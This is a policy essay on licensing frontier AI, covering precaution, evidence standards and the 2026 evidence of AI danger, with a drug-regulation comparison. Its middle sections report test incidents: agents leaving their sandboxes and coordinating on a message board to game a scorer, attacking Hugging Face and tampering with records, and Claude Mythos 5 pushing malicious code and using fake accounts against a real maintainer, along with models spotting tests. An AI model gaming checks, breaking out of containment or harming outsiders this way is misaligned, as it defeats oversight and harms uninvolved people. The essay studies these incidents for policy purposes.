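The precautionary principle has mild and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), takes the mild view that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The inequality is compatible with this version, since it doesn't require certainty either. A stronger version holds that where possible harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Nobody fully understands frontier models, so this version would stop their development.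 Sunstein rejects the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including inaction and regulation, creates some risk, so a rule that forbids risky choices forbids all of them.

Broughel's example is golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He reports estimates that precautionary rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years and that many people in poor countries died as a result. Those deaths belong in $C$. But people who claim a large $C$ should have to support their figures too. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that the reports treated AI as unavoidable and rarely considered slowing or refusing it. The study presents the precautionary principle as a way to make a technology's promoters show what benefits would justify its spread.

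In Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, written in response to Sam Altman's Senate testimony, John McGinnis argues against applying the precautionary principle to AI. He says a licensing agency would do this by making innovators prove that they'll do no harm. He expects investors to avoid companies that might be refused a licence, and established firms to lobby for their rivals to be refused. In his view, licensing could make Americans less safe, because slower progress would leave people more exposed to dangers that AI could help with, such as climate change or an asteroid, and would help hostile countries catch up militarily.

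He also argues that developers can't know what a model will do before they build it, and notes that ChatGPT's abilities surprised its creators. That's a serious problem for a development licence, but less so for a deployment licence, because by then there is a finished model to test. Both kinds of licence face another of his objections, that detailed rules would soon be outdated and a vague standard would give officials enormous discretion.

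McGinnis is less persuasive when he dismisses the danger itself. He asks how an AI could be superintelligent and yet so ignorant of its situation that it wiped out humanity by mistake. But a system could understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with advice from over 100 experts, explains that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend.

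Sunstein (2006) kept a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He thinks it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic, partly because people underrate very large losses. Politicians also tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only long after they leave office. Both mistakes are predictable, which is a reason to correct for them, but someone still has to decide how much precaution is worth taking.

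A more drastic rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it usually makes people worse off. But he finds it attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, or when regulators can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Economists call the last condition Knightian uncertainty, and Sunstein mentions AI as a possible example in *‘We simply do not know’*.

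Even then, maximin is hard to apply when avoiding a disaster means giving up very large gains. For AI licensing, it is also unclear what the worst case is, with or without a licensing system. Without licensing, it might be an AI that people can't control, while with licensing it might be a government that uses its control of the most powerful AI to stay in office for good. Broughel notes that a global totalitarian regime would itself be a form of existential threat. Someone who looks only at worst cases therefore has no way to choose between licensing and not licensing.

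### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman expressed the worry about worst cases mathematically. People have seen few extreme events, so they don't know how widely outcomes can vary. Weitzman showed that this ignorance should make them treat extreme outcomes as more probable than a bell curve would imply. Under a bell curve, the largest losses are so improbable that they barely affect the average, but they can dominate it when the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of a loss shrinks slowly as its size grows.

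Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a loss above $1 trillion and a 1% chance of causing one above $10 trillion, and the chance keeps falling tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion then add about $230 billion to the expected loss, as do losses between $10 trillion and $100 trillion and losses between $100 trillion and $1,000 trillion. The licence from the starting case costs $100 billion and prevents a fifth of the expected loss. An analyst who counts losses only up to $100 trillion will reject it, because it prevents $92 billion. If she counts losses up to $1,000 trillion, she will accept it, because it prevents $138 billion. Her decision depends on whether she includes losses above $100 trillion, which have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and are of a kind that nobody has ever observed.

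In Weitzman's model, if the possible loss is unlimited, so is the amount society should pay to avoid it. Capping the loss makes that amount finite, but it then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. His argument is a good reason not to ignore extreme outcomes just because they're rare, but it's a poor way to decide on a particular licence, partly because abuse of the licensing power may have a fat tail as well. A 0.5% chance that the power helps to bring about a $10 trillion political disaster would account for the whole $50 billion of $E$ in the starting case.

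The usual objection to this kind of argument is that it could justify anything. If $p$ is one in a million, the same licence passes as long as the catastrophe would cost more than $500,000 trillion, a figure anyone can easily reach by counting all the people who might ever be born. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Broughel would put less weight on the cost-benefit sum in such cases and demand evidence that the problem exists and that the solution would work.

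That remedy is mostly right. If a probability rests only on a story, an equally good story will usually support the opposite policy. For example, the model that the agency refused might have found a way to deflect an asteroid. Evidence makes one story count for more than the other. But the objection applies only to tiny probabilities, so it doesn't refute someone who has reasons for putting $p$ at 5% or 10%. Broughel himself accepts strict precaution when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would probably make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

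### What waiting is worth

A legislature can also wait and learn more, as McGinnis recommended in 2023 for existential threats. He thought these threats were distant and expected regulators to have a better idea of which research was dangerous as the threats came closer.

The value of waiting depends on what would be hard to undo, as another invented example shows. It uses the starting case again, with the costs and the danger spread evenly over ten years. Lawmakers think $p$ is equally likely to be 15% or 1%, and they will learn which from a study within a year. The average is 8%, above the 5% threshold, so licensing now looks worthwhile. If they can't repeal the law later, licensing now gains $200 billion if the danger is high and loses $80 billion if it's low, for an expected net value of $60 billion. If they wait for the study and license only if the danger is high, they miss a year of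 protection but avoid the possible $80 billion loss, and the expected value rises to $90 billion.

Either of two changes reverses this result. If half the danger falls in the first year, perhaps because AI is improving very fast, waiting is worth only $30 billion, and lawmakers should act at once, even with a law they can never repeal. Or suppose the danger is spread evenly but lawmakers really can repeal the law after a year if the study is reassuring. Acting now is then worth $96 billion, slightly more than waiting.

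So a licensing requirement that Congress can easily repeal can be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent one. But these requirements tend to last. Licensed firms benefit from the barrier to newcomers, the agency's staff want to keep their jobs, and nobody lobbies for the companies that licensing kept from being founded. Broughel adds that governments keep making new rules without repealing old ones. He wants sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and he would make renewal hard without strong evidence that the licensing was working.

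Some catastrophes cannot be undone, and the chance to prevent one easily can also pass. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the early internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had already identified such weaknesses, but policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the structure, and the flaws remained as the network became commercial. Licensing AI in a hurry carries a similar risk, because an agency designed around the models of 2026 could become just as hard to redesign.

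Waiting also has no value unless lawmakers learn something in the meantime. In the example, a study arrives within a year, but in practice somebody has to commission it and companies have to provide the data.

### The dispute over evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge, so early action may lock in measures that don't work, and waiting may leave society exposed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, but major laws usually take years. Much of the existing knowledge is available only to developers. Tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the same difficulty for loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate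 outside anyone's control. If the risk is substantial, addressing it will take a lot of advance work, but that work costs money and the danger may never materialise.

Many researchers and politicians have called for "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt highly committal policies. Requiring a licence to train models is about the most committal policy short of a ban. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, also asked for rules based on science when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year.

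Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that a very high standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence it demands. Companies choose what to disclose, and their lawyers have reasons to discourage engineers from writing down dangers, because a plaintiff may find what they wrote. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A good record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues also suspect the motives behind calls for more evidence. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more research, and five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had business ties to the AI industry that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

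Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they checked in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

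A power to refuse permission is substantive. Someone who accepts the whole argument therefore has good reason to support registration and reporting now, but no reason yet to support licensing. Licensing can also generate evidence, because applicants have to run tests, but a law that only required the tests would produce the same evidence without giving an agency the power to refuse.

Casper and colleagues also reply to the worry that process rules lead to overreach. They argue that if stricter laws follow, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers. That argument holds for officials acting in good faith, but a register of every large training run would also help an official who wanted to pressure a particular company, even without new evidence of danger.

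Evidence doesn't have to consist of harm that has already happened. *The California Report* points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Broughel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the climate debate. He compares today's uncertainty about AI with the uncertainty about climate in the 1990s, and notes that the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol but roughly met its emissions target anyway. But meeting that target didn't stop the warming, so the example is little help in judging whether waiting was wise.

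In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the probabilities people quote for human extinction by AI rest only on personal judgement. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no class of past events resembles extinction by AI. Physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable theory or physical model.

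Those judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in late 2022, AI experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters, and few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

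Whether such estimates mean anything matters a great deal, because almost any of them would justify a licence. If eight billion lives are valued at only $1 million each, $L$ is $8,000 trillion, and with the other figures from the starting case, the threshold falls to about 1 in 16,000. Even the lower median from the tournament is about 60 times as high. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such calculations, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

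Their criticism of the extinction forecasts is hard to answer, but it doesn't support everything they conclude from it. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast of the same unreliable kind. A reader made roughly this point in a comment under their essay, adding that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. A licence also doesn't need an extinction forecast to justify it. The starting case involves a $10 trillion disaster, such as an engineered epidemic or a long failure of the power grid. For such disasters, people can test whether models give attackers useful help and study how real systems behave, and by late 2026 they had several serious incidents to examine. This evidence won't give an exact $p$, but it may show whether $p$ is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

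### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Broughel, put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, while supporters of the precautionary principle put it on developers. Separating Congress's decision to create a licence from the agency's decisions on individual applications removes part of this disagreement.

When Congress decides, the sponsors should carry the burden of proof. They are asking for a new and possibly irreversible power over people who have done nothing wrong, and they know best how they expect it to work. To meet that burden, they should be able to give a range for each of the five quantities, not just $p$, and say what evidence would change their minds.

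Once a licence exists, it makes sense for the applicant to supply the evidence, because a developer knows what went wrong during training and how the model did in internal tests, and outsiders usually don't. But supplying evidence is different from proving safety. Bengio and colleagues report that scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, of the kind engineers in older safety-critical industries must often give. A law that required such proof would amount to a ban. A licensing law should instead name tests that a careful developer could pass, and specify whether to grant the licence if the results are unclear.

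Officials can err by approving a dangerous model or by refusing a harmless one. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits if it's harmless and cause $200 billion in damage if it isn't. The agency should refuse it if the chance of danger is above about 1%. But suppose the deciding official would get all the blame for a disaster and only a twentieth of the blame for lost benefits. To protect himself, he would refuse any model with a chance of danger above about 0.05%, including those between 0.05% and 1% that are worth approving.

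The reason, McGinnis writes in the Law & Liberty essay, is that voters can see a disaster but don't notice the absence of a company. Critics of slow drug approvals have long made the same complaint, but it probably applies unevenly to frontier AI. If the agency refused a new model from OpenAI, the company would object publicly that day, with senators and millions of customers behind it, while a start-up with 40 employees would close with little notice. An official who wanted to avoid trouble would therefore be too strict with newcomers and perhaps too lenient with the largest developers, whose models are the most likely to be dangerous.

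## Weigh the evidence of danger from AI as of late 2026

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, the case for one rested mostly on argument. By late 2026, researchers had timed AI models on hundreds of tasks, and AI agents (models that carry out long jobs on their own) had broken into real companies' computers.

There are four kinds of evidence of danger from AI. Measurements of capability show what a model could do if it, or its user, tried. Observed misconduct shows that models sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, at least under particular test conditions. Records of actual harm show what got past every defence. Expert forecasts of catastrophes that haven't happened are the weakest evidence, because nobody can check them yet. None of the four gives the probability of a catastrophe directly. Even strong evidence of danger may do little to justify licensing if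 no licence would have prevented what was observed.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a "time horizon" of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person five hours. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would bring the longest horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

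The trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and this changes the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a figure of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model's progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much less impressive than its progress from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but not the recent part.

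Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. This is some comfort to anyone worried about an AI that could plan a coup, but less to anyone worried about hacking, because a computer can easily check whether a break-in worked.

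Developers also use their models to build the next ones. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

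A deployment licence wouldn't affect this work, because it happens inside the company with models it may never sell. A development licence could, and so could the limits on growth in the SAFE AI draft. The measurements are good evidence that AI will soon have abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't settle whether any person or model will use those abilities to cause a catastrophe.

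### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. One agent decided it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately. On 8 July it set up a message board on a server the other agents could reach, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had posted there. They soon had a way of cheating that worked across the exercises.

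About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives these figures in its summary of an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

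Some people will find it reassuring that the motive was so petty. The agents tampered with the record in more than 7% of the transcripts, but the examples were crude trials that were easy to spot, and the investigators saw few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. But hundreds of agents cooperated in attacking a company unrelated to their task for a test score, so even without a sinister goal, a model can evidently do something its makers would never have allowed.

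METR took no payment for the inquiry, which OpenAI agreed to but limited in scope. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, and they looked at only one week. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

A deployment licence would not have helped here, because the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't released; GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A law requiring more testing before release would create more occasions for accidents like this one. A development licence might have helped, but probably not when it was granted, since no official reading a training plan would have foreseen the message board. It would have needed continuing supervision, so that someone outside OpenAI learned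 in May what the agents were doing. A duty to report such behaviour, without any licence, would have had much the same chance of working. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log these incidents and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers involved.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Two weeks later, a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had a similar accident. It was giving several models a hacking exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent targeted real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer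 into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI's staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given them internet access, and Out-Law reports that nobody had told them what they must not do there. Mythos 5 also referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so one innocent explanation is that it thought it was attacking a simulation. Anthropic had given a similar explanation for earlier incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests. It told Congress in a letter that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration"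 that had left the tests connected to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later retreated from that letter.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at AISI tested the innocent explanation by replaying the incident without a real internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 carry on, and in separate runs asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after 16, it attacked in every run they observed. When the researchers added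 a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is fairly damaging to the innocent explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was doing something like motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. A sceptic can fairly answer that an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of the 25 runs, and that most users don't switch off the safeguards.

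The team also built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
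| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the later models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The OpenAI figures rise with each generation, but GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

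A deployment licence is more relevant to this case than to the break-in at Hugging Face. Mythos 5 already had outside users, although Anthropic offered it only by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The licence would apply only if the law counted such limited access as deployment. An agency that had run the 100 exercises beforehand would almost certainly have noticed a rate of 60%. However, AISI designed those exercises in response to the incident, and an agency can't refuse to license a model over behaviour it hasn't thought to test for. If models behave well because they recognise the test, a licence based on passing it is worth much less. The agency would also be running dangerous tests, and AISI's experience shows that officials can lose control of one.

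How much the July incidents should raise someone's estimate of the danger depends largely on how likely they were to happen even if AI is fairly safe. Most of the argument about the incidents is over that probability, and the AISI replays are valuable because they make a high one harder to defend. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, which averages about 5%. She gives the incidents a 90% chance of happening if the higher figure is right, and a 60% chance if the lower one is, because testers had removed safeguards and left the internet within reach. Her estimate should then rise only to about 6%. If she thinks the incidents had just a 10% chance of happening under the lower figure, it should rise to about 9%.

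Incident counts don't settle how dangerous AI is either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found only the four break-ins the company already knew about, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. Mythos 5's much higher rate, nine runs out of 43, came from a hard exercise in which the model had kept failing by legitimate means, so it may not reflect ordinary use.

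### Why METR still thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its own models, raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment.

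The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could veto publication, though the company removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had reached a similar verdict in May about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of the model automating research was very low but thought Anthropic had failed to show this. METR (2026) said that, among other faults, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

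Opponents of licensing can reasonably cite these reviews, since METR is not complacent and still didn't think the models of July 2026 were likely to cause a catastrophe. But a model's weakness protects us only temporarily, and METR's own measurements show that protection eroding quickly. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had chosen as an early warning. A law passed in 2027 would apply to models several doublings beyond them.

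A licensing agency may not be able to judge these models any better. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), says that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An agency with legal powers could demand documents that a company would rather keep private, as could an auditor with the same powers, but neither could require a reliable test, because none has been invented.

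### The harm so far

None of the test accidents of 2026 seems to have come close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The intrusions at Hugging Face and the companies that Claude got into were real, but break-ins of that size are common in computer security.

A broader measure is the number of recorded software flaws, which had passed 100,000 for 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that AI would find flaws faster than anyone could cope with and attackers would exploit them all. Many of the people looking for flaws are defenders who want to fix them,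 and once a flaw is recorded, defenders at least know about it.

If the 1.4% share applies to the whole of both years, the number of flaws that attackers exploited still roughly doubled along with the total, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to around 1,400 in 2026. That count doesn't measure how much damage each exploited flaw did. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and these figures don't resolve it. A deployment licence might have slowed the surge by holding back the models that are best at finding flaws, but it would also have kept those models from defenders, and the flaws would still have existed.

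The case for a deployment licence is stronger for biological weapons, because the danger comes from customers and an agency can test the finished model and make working safeguards a condition of release. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In a later statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company saw "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help with biology and that it had blocked possible attempts at misuse. There is also some evidence that companies need checking. According to the ai.rud.is post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it hadn't noticed earlier. A regular audit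 might have caught the gap even if a licensing check at launch had missed it.

### Forecasts and the best sceptical reading

Experts have recently predicted AI capabilities poorly, usually guessing too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra says she forecast in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR measured 27 hours in November, close to her original figure, but the tasks had become harder, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

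None of this shows that forecasts of catastrophe are also too low, because a catastrophe requires more than a capable model. Somebody or something must also use that capability, and defences must fail. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though the systems were improving in relevant ways. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was in the future.

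Besides criticising extinction forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader sceptical case, based on the same gap between ability and effect, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. That would leave time to discover a badly behaved system before it had much power. They favour defences close to the harm, such as better filters for fraudulent emails, over trying to keep capable models out of circulation. They also argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few firms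 and leave society less able to cope when one of them failed.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. Kapoor told reporters that he wasn't surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The July accidents were partly failures of ordinary computer security, and AISI's first response was to improve its containment and monitoring. A sceptic can accept all the investigators' findings and conclude that laboratories need better sandboxes.

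The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the argument's reliance on slow adoption. The agents gained access to an outside company by hacking during a test, without anyone having decided to trust them with it, and before most people could have used the main model. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against an agent that gets out of its developer's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that defences will keep up, but their argument requires this to be true inside the laboratories as well as in the wider economy.

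### What would change minds

A sceptic should be much more concerned if a model attacked outsiders in ordinary commercial use, with its safeguards on and a clear instruction not to. The closest examples so far are the 3 runs out of 25 in AISI's simulation. Published trials showing that novices could complete the difficult steps towards a biological weapon with a model's help, but not without it, would also be strong evidence. To persuade a sceptic that licensing is needed, the evidence would also have to show that milder rules had failed, for example that a developer had seen alarming results, reported them as the law required and released the model anyway.

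A supporter of licensing should worry less if models kept behaving well in tests they couldn't recognise as tests, while the models' time horizons grew another tenfold. Another reason to worry less would be if outside reviewers with full access concluded that a highly capable model was safe because of its training and safeguards. And if attackers exploited fewer flaws while AI kept finding more of them, the fear of AI-assisted hacking would look exaggerated.

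Some useful evidence already exists but isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted version, which it could do without first creating a licensing system.

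## Compare with the licensing of drugs, reactors and aircraft

The lack of a reliable test for whether a powerful AI model is safe doesn't by itself rule out licensing. When Congress first required drug companies to show that their medicines were safe, in 1938, they had few agreed ways to do so, and the requirement pushed them to develop some. Supporters of licensing AI often cite drugs, reactors and aircraft as dangerous products that governments made remarkably safe, while opponents point to the delays and costs in the same industries. Both sides have good evidence, so it helps to look at what made licensing work in each industry and whether frontier AI is similar enough.

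### Drugs

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company developed a liquid version of the strep throat drug sulfanilamide that children would find easier to take. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the company shipped 633 crates. The elixir killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995).

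The law didn't require anyone to test a medicine for toxicity before selling it. A stricter bill had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the law. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, adds that lawmakers had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but still hadn't acted. They acted after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Draft AI bills are therefore worth reading carefully even when they have no chance of passing, because after a disaster Congress may turn to whichever draft is ready.

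The 1938 law made drug companies submit evidence of safety to the FDA. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling, so a drug could go on sale just because the FDA was slow to review it.

Thalidomide led Congress to strengthen drug licensing in 1962. The sedative was already on sale in Europe when Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, asked for more data on it, and she kept asking until doctors there linked it to thousands of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the existing law had worked, since the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. But companies could still hand out experimental drugs to doctors with little supervision, and the 1962 amendments let the FDA control those trials. The amendments also required proof that a drug works,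 in addition to proof that it is safe, and removed the time limit on FDA review, so delays at the agency now kept drugs off the market.

The requirement to prove effectiveness came from earlier Senate hearings about overpriced drugs that offered no special benefit, and had little to do with thalidomide. Regulation (2024), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the new rules wouldn't have kept thalidomide out, and quotes two drug researchers who say that finding the danger depended on testing the right strain of rodent. Similarly, the break-in at Hugging Face may help to pass a law requiring deployment licences, even though such a licence would not have prevented it.

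A company first tests a new drug on animals and then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people, which takes up to 30 days. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, with the number eventually reaching thousands. A single phase can last up to four years. FDA reviewers then typically take 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug.

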